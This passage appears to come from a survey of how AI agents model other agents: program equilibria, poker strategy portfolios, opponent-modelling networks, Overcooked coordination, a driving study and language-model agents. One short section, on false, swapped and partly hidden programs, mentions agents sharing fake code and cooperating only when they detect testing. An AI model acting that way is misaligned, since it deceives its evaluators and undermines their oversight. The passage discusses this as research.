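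The programs examined the other's code most in the first stage and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents moved towards simple programs like tit-for-tat that react to the other's moves. The agents still adapted to the code they had read, and about 90 percent of the later programs showed some reaction to the other agent's previous program. In simulated evolution, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but pure payoff-maximisers took over in the Coin Game.

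In Lin and colleagues' method, o4-mini reads one agent's code and writes a best response for the other, then revises it using error messages and the results of play. The two agents take turns being updated this way. In tests, they played three games in which both agents get the same payoff. In one, the best pair of actions gives each agent 11, but if only one agent plays its part, both can lose 30. The agents found the best pair almost immediately in all three.

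They did less well at collecting food on a grid, where both agents had to load each item together. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but the average fluctuated and fell towards the end, and some of the code crashed. All of Lin and colleagues' tasks had shared rewards, so no agent had a reason to hide its program or exploit the other. The language model takes the other agent's code into account when it writes a policy, but the finished policies don't read each other's code during play, so unlike FairBot, they can't punish a player who submits a different program.

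### False, swapped and partly hidden programs

Kovařík and colleagues note that an agent might share a fake program, change the real one after sharing it, or refuse to share anything in order to protect its privacy or trade secrets. A program that can tell a simulation from the real interaction could also cooperate only when someone is testing it, and this may become harder to prevent as AI agents become more capable.

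Duclaux and colleagues consider players who can always replace their programs with ones that act differently but look the same to the other player. They prove that the only outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are then the ordinary Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing a program on sample inputs does not help if its owner can make it behave differently on all other inputs.

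A player may still have good reasons to reveal its program. Bobble, for example, earns nothing unless Alice trusts it. Oesterheld told Filan that a charity could publish the code that determines how it spends its money.

Cooperation may not require full transparency either. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a prisoner's dilemma with eight programs, including a version of FairBot, that received only partial information about which program they faced. In one test, each program cooperated only if it was at least 80 percent sure of facing a program it would cooperate with under full information. When the information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 percent confidence could cooperate once the information removed 14 percent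 of the uncertainty, while those that required certainty needed full transparency.

These thresholds depend on an assumed answer to an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. If that answer is wrong, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. The players also had to choose from the eight programs, so none could write a new one designed to look cooperative and then defect.

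## Anticipating others without a separate model

Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ situations that a player can tell apart, and an opponent may act differently in each one. A match of 3,000 hands shows an agent only a tiny fraction of them. In *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013) argue that an agent therefore can't learn a full explicit model of its opponent during a match unless it already knows a lot about how the opponent plays. Even with such a model, the agent would still need to compute a robust response to it, such as a restricted Nash response, which takes too long to do during play in a game of this size.

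### A portfolio of ready-made strategies

Bard and colleagues' agent does the slow computation before the match, when it builds a small portfolio of robust strategies. During the match, it estimates how much each strategy would win against the current opponent and plays the more successful ones more often. It never estimates how often the opponent raises or folds. With four strategies, it learns only four numbers about the opponent, however large the game is.

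The strategies themselves do come from explicit models. Bard and colleagues used the records of 13 programs from a 2010 poker competition, with at least 8.4 million hands for each, to compute a robust response to each program's recorded play. The same computation produced a "mimic" that imitates the program. They then built the portfolio one strategy at a time, each time adding the one that would most increase the agent's winnings against the mimics, assuming the agent knew which strategy to use against each.

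During play, the agent mixes its strategies. Each strategy's weight depends on exp(η × its estimated total winnings), where η is a constant, and the weight never falls below 2 percent. This is Boltzmann choice applied to whole strategies instead of single actions.

Every hand updates the estimates for all the strategies. If a strategy was twice as likely as the mixture to make the bets the agent made, the hand's result counts double for that strategy. The agent also works out what the same bets would have earned with other cards, since the opponent couldn't see its cards and would have reacted the same way. The 2 percent minimum matters because the agent learns nothing about bets it never makes.

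The table gives average winnings against the mimics, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand.

| Agent | Against the four mimics its portfolio covers | Against all 13 mimics |
|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 369 | 174 |
| One robust response to the four programs' pooled data | 683 | 275 |
| Portfolio of 13 | 660 | 290 |
| Portfolio of four | 733 | 293 |

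The larger portfolio contained every strategy in the smaller one but did worse against the four mimics, because the agent spent more hands trying unsuitable strategies. Bard and colleagues then ran both portfolios, still based on the 2010 data, against the programs from the 2011 competition. The portfolio of four averaged 317 and would have won, compared with 277 for the original winner, Calamari.

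A portfolio can help only if one of its strategies suits the opponent. If none of an agent's strategies plays much paper, it can't exploit an opponent that always plays rock, even after a thousand rounds. *Online Agent Modelling in Human-Scale Problems* (Bard, 2016) notes that the number of deterministic strategies needed to cover every possible opponent grows exponentially with the number of situations in the game. The kind of strategy matters too. Bard recalls an earlier test in which a portfolio of plain best responses beat equilibrium play against the opponents it was built for, but did very badly against new ones. A portfolio of restricted Nash responses beat equilibrium play against both.

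Selection methods of this kind guarantee that the agent will earn nearly as much as if it had used its best single strategy throughout. But the guarantee holds the opponent's actual moves fixed, and an opponent that adapts might have reacted differently to another strategy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating against any fixed list of moves. An agent using such a method would therefore drift towards constant defection, even against tit-for-tat.

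### Networks that take in the other agent's behaviour

A neural network can learn its strategies and how to choose among them at the same time. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) extended a Q-network, which estimates the value of each action, with a second network for information about the opponent. In a simple soccer game, this information included the opponent's latest move and how often the opponent had approached the agent, avoided the agent or won the ball. In one version, several "expert" networks each estimate the actions' values, and the opponent's behaviour determines how much weight each expert gets.

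The soccer opponent either attacked or defended for a whole game. An ordinary Q-network trained against both kinds earned an average reward of 0.81 per game against attackers and 0.50 against defenders. With the opponent network, the averages were about 0.87 and 0.49, close to the 0.90 and 0.50 of networks that specialised in one kind of opponent. He and colleagues also tested their design on quiz bowl, where the first player to buzz answers the question. In one example, the agent usually buzzed just before its opponent. If the opponent had already answered wrongly and dropped out, the agent waited for more clues.

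This design is implicit because the network learns only to estimate the values of the agent's actions and never has to forecast the opponent's next move. He et al. also tried training the opponent network to predict the opponent's action or type, which brings the design closer to an explicit model. Even then, the agent chooses its action from the network's internal features, not from the prediction.

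Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of agents moving around a grid, without acting there itself. One component turns an agent's past episodes into an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises its character. A second summarises what the agent has done in the current episode. A third uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action, which object it will pick up and where it will go. At run time, ToMnet needs the agent's moves and the whole grid as input. ToMnet would be an explicit model for any planner that used its predictions, even though nobody programmed it with beliefs or goals. *ToMCAT* extends the design to teams, with a single network that can predict any teammate from the point of view of any other.

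In many tasks, an agent can't see everything the other agent does. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020) developed Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM) to address this in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An encoder turns the agent's own observations and past actions into an embedding, and a decoder learns to reconstruct from it what the other agent is currently seeing and doing. Training the decoder requires the other agent's real observations and actions, which designers can get in a simulator but seldom from people. After training, LIAM drops the decoder and no longer needs the other agent's data. The policy receives the embedding alongside the agent's own observations.

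In one test, two agents each had to find the landmark of their own colour, but each could see only the other's colour. An agent that reconstructs what its partner sees therefore learns its own colour. LIAM identified the colour correctly more than 90 percent of the time after ten steps. In one episode the agent was red, but by the seventh step its reconstruction showed blue and it set off for the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and watching how its partner reacted, and after the tenth step it turned towards the red landmark.

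LIAM counts as an explicit model, although its policy never receives a readable prediction. Its encoder learns only by predicting the other agent, and a designer who keeps the decoder can turn the embedding back into a prediction. The method fails if the other agent's actions don't affect anything the agent observes, because the embedding then describes only an average partner.

### Choosing what to predict

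*Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (2018) introduced an encoder that computes an embedding of an agent's policy from a few episodes of play. The encoder learns both to predict an agent's actions and to tell agents apart. *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an encoder that learns only to recognise whether two records of play come from the same agent. Both encoders need a record of what the agent observed and did.

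In Leduc hold'em, the paper's own encoder was right 58 percent of the time about which of 500 agents had produced a record, compared with 39 percent for the 2018 encoder and 0.2 percent for guessing. But the 2018 encoder was slightly better at predicting how much an agent would win against a random opponent. Its error was 32 percent lower than that of always predicting the average, compared with 28 percent lower for the paper's own encoder. Encoders that read the agents' network weights instead of their play did no better than predicting the average.

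The most useful prediction also depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent needs to know the other's next move, while in chess it also needs to know how the game is likely to develop. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti et al., 2026) therefore combines four encoders, trained respectively to predict the other agents' next actions, their current observations, the future state of the game and the agent's own future reward. Another component learns how much to use each encoder, based on what improves the agent's reward. Like LIAM, the system needs only the agent's own observations and actions at run time.

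In two of the four test games, the encoder for future reward influenced the combined embedding most. In Kuhn poker, where the agent has to work out a hidden card, the encoders for observations and future states mattered more. The system is partly explicit, since three of its encoders predict other agents or the state of the game. The fourth predicts the agent's own payoff, much as Bard and colleagues' agent predicts its payoff for each of its strategies.

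*ToM2Vec* (2026) trains an agent to predict its partner's internal activity instead of its behaviour. The agent and its partner have to be the same model during training so that their internal activity is comparable.

### How varied partners can teach inference

A policy with a memory can learn to act as if it were inferring its partner's type, without any component that predicts the partner. Suppose designers train such a policy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against equal numbers of the three types from the earlier example: always cooperate, tit-for-tat and always defect. In some training games the policy will cooperate, defect and then cooperate again, while its partner cooperates twice and then defects. In about 95 percent of these games, the partner is playing tit-for-tat.

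The policy receives the same history in all of these games, so it must respond the same way in each. The response with the highest average reward is the best one against a partner that is 95 percent likely to be tit-for-tat. Type-based reasoning reaches this response using Bayes' rule, whereas the policy learns it by trial and error. No part of the policy has to output the 95 percent figure.

The match is exact only if training finds the best possible policy and the policy's memory keeps all relevant information. The share of each type in training acts as the prior, so a policy that rarely faced constant defectors will be slow to recognise one. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment by Weis and colleagues, agents trained against random fixed strategies learned to adapt within a game in this way.

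Rabinowitz and colleagues tested the same idea for predictions. They trained ToMnet on agents that chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent strongly favoured one action, and in another, most agents mixed several. The best forecast adds imaginary observations to the real ones, as in fictitious play, with 0.01 of each action for the first population and 3 of each for the second. After an agent steps left once, the predicted probability that it will step left again should be 1.01/1.05, or 0.96, in the first population and 4/16, or 0.25, in the second.

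ToMnet's forecasts came close to these ideal ones without being given the formula. It also learned to handle a mixture of both populations. Rabinowitz and colleagues consider this unsurprising, given earlier general results on inference and meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn from new data. Their result doesn't guarantee that a policy trained only for reward will do as well, because reward provides less information about a partner than the partner's next move does.

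### Looking for models inside trained policies

Researchers can find out what a trained policy represents by using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the network's internal activity. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks. The agents' networks had no memory and no component for predicting the others. From the first hidden layer of an agent's network, a probe predicted another agent's final landmark with 50 to 70 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Accuracy was lower from the second layer and about the same as guessing from the network's output.

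The probe also predicted the others' goals less accurately from the network's inputs than from its first layer, so the network had made those goals easier to decode. This does not show that the policy uses the information. To find out, researchers would have to change the relevant activity in the network and see whether the agent moves differently.

A probe can also succeed simply because an agent's behavior barely varies. When Matiisen and colleagues used the standard training method, one agent went to the third landmark in 99 percent of successful episodes, so a probe could predict its destination almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. They avoided this by shuffling the order of the agents in each training episode.

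Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues used a probe to identify an agent's opponent from an embedding trained to predict the agent's own future reward. In all three games tested, the probe's accuracy was well above chance and higher than with an untrained network of the same design. An agent that learns only to predict its own reward can thus also end up with information about its opponent's identity.

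A network may contain information that researchers fail to find. Rabinowitz and colleagues saw no structure in ToMnet's embeddings of more complex agents until they retrained the network with a penalty on how much information the embeddings could hold. Some of the numbers in the embeddings then varied with the kind of agent ToMnet was observing, and others with the object that agent preferred. The embeddings also separated one kind of agent into two groups that followed walls in opposite directions, a difference the researchers had not known about.

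### New partners and hidden mistakes

Agents trained together can come to depend on each other's habits. Matiisen and colleagues paired the agent that favoured the third landmark with two simple agents that each always went to a fixed landmark. When the simple agents left the third landmark free, the group covered all three in 78 percent of episodes. That fell to 5 percent when they left the first free and 2 percent when they left the second free. Shuffling the agents during training largely fixed this dependence, but training each agent with several versions of its partners did not.

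Explicit models also do worse when the other agents are unfamiliar. ToMnet made worse predictions about populations it had not trained on, and every method that Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tested generally earned less against new opponents. But an explicit model is easier to extend. A designer who discovers a new kind of partner can add one type to a type-based agent. A policy without a separate model needs more training, which may also change how it behaves towards familiar partners.

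Mistakes are also harder to trace without a separate model. When the LIAM agent set off for the wrong landmark, the decoder showed that it had inferred the wrong colour. A policy without a predictor that made the same mistake might have misread its partner or learned to navigate badly. A probe might help distinguish these explanations, but it wouldn't correct the mistake.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) makes such checks easier by having a network output probabilities for named intentions, such as a partner's intention to pick up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked. But the designers have to list the intentions in advance, and the game has to supply the correct answers during training.

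## Experiments comparing explicit and implicit modelling

*The Effectiveness of Opponent Modelling in a Small Imperfect Information Game* (Hoehn, 2006) compares explicit and implicit modelling in Kuhn poker against opponents with fixed policies. Hoehn wanted to find out which difficulties of modelling an opponent remain when the game is tiny.

The explicit modeller estimates how its opponent plays and computes a best response. If the opponent moves second, the modeller needs to estimate only two numbers: how often the opponent calls a bet with the middle card, and how often it bets with the lowest card after the first player passes. The implicit modeller chooses among ready-made strategies, as Bard and colleagues' agent does. It chooses with an algorithm called Exp3, which Hoehn adapted to do better in short matches because a match against a person may last only 50 or 100 hands.

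Each modeller collected information up to a "switching hand" and then committed to the strategy that looked best. Hoehn measured how much that strategy would win per hand, and how much the agent would win over the whole match, including the hands it spent learning. A later switch can improve the first measure but lower the second. Suppose an agent loses 0.05 per hand while it learns. After 50 hands it can find a response that wins 0.03 per hand, and after 100 hands one that wins 0.05. In a match of 200 hands, switching after 50 gives a total of 2, while switching after 100 gives 0. In a match of 1,000 hands the totals are 26 and 40, so the later switch is better.

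Even in this setting, the modellers often failed to find the best response. Folds still hid some of the cards, and the luck of the deal made differences between strategies hard to detect.

### Merging in front of another driver

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in human-robot interaction (HRI) with a robot car in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and another car is coming up from behind. The robot can let that car pass, or it can get a higher reward by merging into the left lane in front of it and counting on the driver to make room.

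The researchers compared three ways for the robot to learn:

- A goal-directed planner assumes that the driver maximises a weighted sum of progress, comfort, distance from other cars and similar features. It learns the weights from the driver's behaviour.
- A black-box planner uses a neural network to predict what the driver will do, given both cars' past movements and the robot's plan. It assumes nothing about goals.
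- A model-free learner doesn't predict the driver at all and learns by trial and error which actions earn most.

The first two have explicit models, one intentional and the other subintentional, so only the third is an implicit modeller. The "human" driver was a program in every test, and in the first test it behaved exactly as the goal-directed planner assumed.

Both planners began with recordings of the driver alone on the road, which contained no reactions to other cars. The goal-directed planner still merged in front from the start, because it modelled the driver as wanting to avoid collisions and so predicted that the driver would slow down for a car moving into the lane. The black-box network could not learn this reaction from the recordings, so its planner let the driver pass.

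The black-box planner didn't improve with more data from a robot driving near the other car at constant speed, or with data from its own trips. It never tried to merge in front of the other car, so those trips gave no evidence that the driver would make room. It matched the goal-directed planner only after Swamy and colleagues added examples of the best possible driving, and even then it needed about ten times as much data. The model-free learner used several orders of magnitude more data and still did much worse. Part of that gap is unrelated to predicting drivers, because the planners were given a model of how cars move and the model-free learner had to learn this from data.

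Swamy and colleagues then altered the driver in eight ways that made the goal-directed assumption false. One driver couldn't see cars in its blind spot, another planned only one step ahead, and a third stopped in panic when a car came too close behind. The goal-directed planner still did better with little data. The black-box planner caught up in most cases but didn't overtake it. When the researchers trained both planners on the original driver and then switched to an altered one, the goal-directed planner again tended to do better, partly because some of the altered drivers were slower and easier to merge in front of.

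These results come from one task with simulated drivers. Swamy and colleagues expect that in most tasks a black-box model would perform best, given enough data of the right kind.

### Training partners for a cooking game

A model-free learner can get far more data if its designers simulate the other agent. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) trained each agent for a billion steps in the cooking game Overcooked. Its games with people ran at five steps a second, so a person would need more than six years to supply that much practice. But designers have to decide how the simulated partners behave, and researchers have disagreed about whether those partners should imitate people.

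In the simplified version of Overcooked that most of these experiments use, two cooks fill a pot with three ingredients, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for every soup. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens, and trained a network to copy their moves. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this network as its partner. The finished agent doesn't use the network to choose its moves, just as AssistanceZero can act without its predictions, so it is an implicit modeller that learned from an explicit model.

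Sixty people each played with one of three kinds of agent. The agent trained with the copy scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play or in a small population of other agents. It did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the two in the other two kitchens. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually relied on everyone going round in one direction, and kept colliding with people until they gave way. The agent trained with the copy could either lead or follow.

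Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that used a model of its partner during play. It did well when the model was exactly right. When the partner was instead a second model, trained on different recordings from the same kitchens, the planner got stuck in loops and could do much worse. In this test, the agent that relied on an explicit model during play was the more fragile one, though the test covered only two kitchens and involved no real people.

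Carroll and colleagues raised a rival explanation for their main result. The copy of human play acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so training with it may prepare an agent for a wider range of situations, whether or not the copy resembles people. They thought this explanation unlikely. Strouse and colleagues then showed that training with varied partners could achieve a lot without any human data.

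The Fictitious Co-Play method trains 32 agents separately by self-play and saves each one at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. Agents from separate runs develop different habits, and agents saved at different stages differ in skill. A final agent then trains with these 96 partners, which no longer learn, so it has to adapt to them.

In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a variety of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained on a copy of human play. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the one trained on human play, though this result was only just significant (p = 0.047). The agent's performance depended heavily on having less skilled training partners. When Strouse and colleagues left out the untrained and half-trained ones,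 its average with a simulated human fell from 10.6 soups to 4.7. Training with 4 agents instead of 32 lowered the average only to 8.4, and increasing the number to 128 raised it only to 10.8.

The agent trained with a copy of human play again did better than the agent trained by self-play, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result. The experiment compares one human-like partner with 96 artificial ones, so it also doesn't separate the effect of human data from the effect of variety. The copy learned from less data than in Carroll and colleagues' study, with 12,000 steps per kitchen instead of 18,000.

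### What the artificial partners missed

The 96 partners used to train the Fictitious Co-Play agent had different habits and skills, but they were all trained for the same score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of what can go wrong when a person has other preferences. The person dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup, but the agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless.

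*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two sources of partners more directly. The researchers trained a network on data from either people or artificial agents, and it generated new partners by blending the styles in that data. For both sources, agents trained with the generated partners did better in tests with real people than agents trained with the original partners. Contrary to earlier results, human data worked better than artificial populations, especially in a new and more complicated kitchen.

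Other researchers put a model of the partner back into the finished agent. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) estimates what type of teammate it has and adjusts during play. When paired with artificial partners, it did better overall than earlier methods, and it also worked well with people. Its designers claim this only for partners whose strategies resemble those in training.

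*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* tests what an explicit model of the partner adds by comparing two methods that use the same ten training partners. One trains a single agent with all ten. The other groups partners that play alike, trains a specialist for each group, and chooses among the specialists by predicting a new partner's intentions. The second method matched or beat the single agent in six of seven kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it.

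The lead of the agent that selected specialists grew as the researchers increased the number of training partners from 5 to 75 in the hardest kitchen. They explain this with a small signalling game in which one player sees a number from 1 to 4 and signals it with one of four letters, and the other has to guess the number. There are 24 ways to match the letters to the numbers, and each pair that trains together settles on its own code. A single agent did about as well as one that selected specialists when there were few codes in training, but with many codes the single agent stopped adapting and settled on a compromise. Every partner in these experiments was a program, so the results may not carry over to people.

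Training with varied partners has also continued to improve results. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), agents that had trained with varied, imperfect partners worked well with 40 people and collided with them less often. In one test in *PopGen* (2026), the partner plated and served soup but never fetched an onion. An agent trained by the paper's own method put about five onions per game in the pot. The self-play agent put in none, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent did little, because both had learned to concentrate on plating.

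Carroll and colleagues wanted to train one agent for arbitrary kitchens, since that might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with varied kitchens and partners. They tested it and five rivals with 73 people in two kitchens. The agent scored significantly higher than all five, although it had never trained in those kitchens and four of the rivals had. Participants also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating.

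This agent has a component that predicts what the kitchen will look like after the agent's next action. That also depends on what the partner does, so the component has to anticipate the partner. The component predicted people's movements better than chance. When Zhang and colleagues trained agents without it, agents from separate training runs cooperated less well with each other.

As in LIAM, the policy receives a learned summary of the game so far, not the predictions themselves. The researchers could also tell from that summary how skilled an artificial partner was. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but finished filling another pot if the partner was not. The study with people didn't include a version without the predictor, so it doesn't show how much prediction contributed to its results.

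### Foraging in fog

An agent that can see everything may have little use for predicting where another agent is going. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, varied how much an agent could see. Two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid, and each sees up to two cells away in thick fog or five in thin fog. One map has seven pieces of food scattered behind walls, and the other has five close together.

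Both learning agents use the same method to estimate the value of each move. One also has an explicit model, a network that outputs a map of where its opponent is probably heading. During training, the researchers label each stretch of play with the food the opponent eventually reached. They train this network before the rest of the agent, because otherwise the agent learns to ignore the network's early, useless maps and never starts using them.

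The learners trained against a forager that heads for the nearest food. Petran and Edelkamp also tested them against a forager that picks food at random and against a tracker, which sees the whole map and races to the food nearest the learner. The table shows how many more pieces of food per game the agent with the model collected on the sparse map than the agent without one. For the last column, the researchers blanked the prediction after training.

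| Opponent | Fog | Lead with the prediction | Lead with the prediction blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training opponent | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Training opponent | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random forager | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Random forager | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The model helped against both foragers but made almost no difference against the tracker. The learner cannot see a forager's target, so predicting it adds information. The tracker's target depends on where the learner is and where it is going, which the learner already knows.

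With the prediction blanked, the agent got 1.10 fewer pieces of food per game against the training opponent in thick fog and 0.48 fewer in thin fog, so it relied on the prediction more when it could see less. This test probably overstates how useful the prediction was, because the agent had never seen a blank map in training and some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input.

These figures come from agents that learned from rewards up to three steps ahead. When the agents learned from only one step at a time, the agent without a model often failed to learn a good policy, while the agent with a model never failed this way. In this one-step setting, the modelling agent's lead against the training opponent in thin fog was 1.50, and 0.84 of it remained after blanking, so much of the model's benefit in this case came during training.

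On the dense map, the lead was never more than 0.23 where the agent without a model had learned well. Losing a piece of food matters little there because another is close by. Better information about positions can also replace some of the model's predictions. When Petran and Edelkamp gave both agents a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were, the average lead on the sparse map fell from 0.96 to 0.04 in thin fog, but only from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog.

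Each setting had only three training runs, and some results varied so much between runs that the average means little. The lead of 0.31 against the random forager, for example, had a standard deviation of 0.31. Petran and Edelkamp also excluded one collapsed run of the agent without a model from the one-step comparisons in thick fog. All the opponents followed fixed scripts, and the random forager was new only to the policy, since the predictor had seen it before. The predictor also used up to 50 past observations that the agent without a model didn't have, so part of the gain may come from having a memory.

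### Accuracy and reward

In each of these studies, the researchers judged agents mainly by their rewards, but a more accurate prediction doesn't always bring a higher reward. One of the altered drivers in the merging study was aggressive and tried to stay in front of the robot. The goal-directed planner wrongly predicted that this driver would slow down, merged in front, and got a higher reward than the black-box planner. Merging in front of this driver was better over the whole trip but not over the five steps that both planners looked ahead, so the wrong prediction made up for the planner's short horizon.

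Some tasks hardly need an accurate prediction. In an earlier version of the study, the robot was behind another car, and its goal was to get that car to move out of the way. Most wrong predictions still had the driver leaving the lane, so they led to the same plan as a correct prediction. Swamy and colleagues changed the task so that predicting the driver's reaction would matter more, so their results come from a setting chosen to reward a good model.

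Choosing the right action more often may not raise an agent's score. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* counts how often each method chose the same action as the teammate its partner had trained with. A rival method that updates its beliefs about the partner by Bayes' rule matched that teammate more often than the paper's own method, but scored lower on average. The count gives every step equal weight, although blocking a narrow passage at the wrong moment can lower the score more than many minor mismatches.

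Prediction accuracy and reward can also rise together without one causing the other. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent predicted people's movements better in games with higher scores. They suggest that skilled players are easier to predict, although good predictions may have helped those teams.

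## Language-model agents that reason about others

A language model learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote, and much of that text concerns what people did, said and wanted. It can therefore predict what others will do without a component built for that purpose. A designer who relies on this ability is using implicit modelling. Alternatively, the designer can have the language model write down hypotheses about the other agent, test them against that agent's behaviour, and plan using the one that passes. The main reason to do this extra work is that language models often predict another agent correctly but don't use the prediction when they choose their own actions.

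### Knowing the next move and using it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that made the same move every time. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. They measure the first by prediction errors and the second by regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned against that agent minus the reward actually earned. A player that moves at random has a regret of 1 per round in this game, because it breaks even on average when it could win every time.

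The last column of the table shows the regret each player would have had if it had played the best reply to its own predictions.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret from following its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 97% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 64% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

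Llama 2 predicted the program almost perfectly and still played barely better than chance. Mixtral had a regret of 0.64 even with the prediction in its prompt. Riemer and colleagues then told a later model, Llama 3 70B, which move the program was about to make, which is enough information for a few lines of code to look up the best reply. The model's regret was still 0.24, or 0.15 with a reminder to maximise its reward, while the simple program got 0.08 without any such help.

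The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason step by step, showed the opposite pattern, playing well but predicting badly when asked. It also did poorly with some partners that react to its moves. Against a tit-for-tat player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, its regret was 4.79 per round, compared with 0.25 for the simple program.

All these models are old by now. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, Ackerman (2026) found that models released before mid-2025 failed every task, while more recent ones matched people at modelling what others know and believe. Even the best recent models failed to model their own mental states unless they could first write out their reasoning. This is good evidence of progress, but it doesn't show how well the newer models adapt to one partner over a hundred rounds.

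The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still discusses the "knowing-doing gap" as a criticism of theory-of-mind tests. *MINDGAMES* (2026) argues that questions about short stories cannot measure how a model responds to others over a long interaction, and offers a set of games instead. Games also have problems. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) covers 1,855 games with seven frontier models, and its main findings about what such games measure concern whether the models' responses were valid and how the prompts framed the task.

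### Hypotheses in words

Hypothetical Minds, an agent from 2024 that ran mainly on GPT-4, makes the language model commit to a prediction and then checks it. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, describe a cycle that repeats after each encounter with another agent:

1. GPT-4 reads the record of past encounters and writes a hypothesis about the other agent's strategy, such as "it always plays rock". It also sees its best earlier hypotheses, so it can refine them.
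2. For the new hypothesis and up to five old ones, it predicts what the other agent will do next.
3. Each hypothesis has a value V, which changes to V + 0.3(r − V), where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong.
4. When a value reaches 0.7, the agent plans on that hypothesis. If none has reached 0.7, it plans on the newest.

A hypothesis that starts at 0 needs four correct predictions in a row, which raise V to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. A single error then lowers V to 0.23. Even a hypothesis with the maximum value of 1 falls to 0.4 after one error. The agent therefore quickly notices when another agent changes its strategy, but it also drops a true hypothesis about an agent that sometimes departs from its strategy by mistake.

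This resembles type-based reasoning, except that the language model generates the types during play. The designer does not have to list them in advance, but the model still has to generate the true one.

Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios across four environments from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated multi-agent tasks. In one environment, two agents walk around a map collecting resources that stand for rock, paper and scissors, then confront each other. The baselines included three agents built on the same language model and two trained by reinforcement learning. One of the language-model baselines, PlanReAct, had the same design without the hypotheses, so comparing it with the full agent shows what the hypotheses add.

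Hypothetical Minds scored highest in all nine two-player rock-paper-scissors scenarios, in six of eight scenarios with eight players, and in every scenario of a cooking task. Its lead in the cooking task was significant only when the partner did its share of the work. When the partner did nothing, there was little to anticipate, and the other language-model agents did fairly well.

OPRE, one of the agents trained by reinforcement learning, scored highest overall in the prisoner's dilemma. Cross and colleagues point out that a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat scores well in this game without identifying the partner. OPRE also seems to have collected resources more efficiently. The GPT-4 agent often crossed the map for something it could have picked up nearby, and modeling the other agent well could not make up for this.

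When Cross and colleagues removed parts of the agent's design in the two-player rock-paper-scissors task, GPT-4 still sometimes reached the right hypothesis by reasoning, but it did so reliably only when the agent scored its hypotheses. The biggest gain came from keeping any earlier hypotheses at all, and keeping more than three added little. Checking hypotheses also offset some of the computation it required, because the agent made eight calls to GPT-4 per step while searching and only two once a hypothesis had passed. These results come from five episodes per scenario.

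### A causal graph of the opponent

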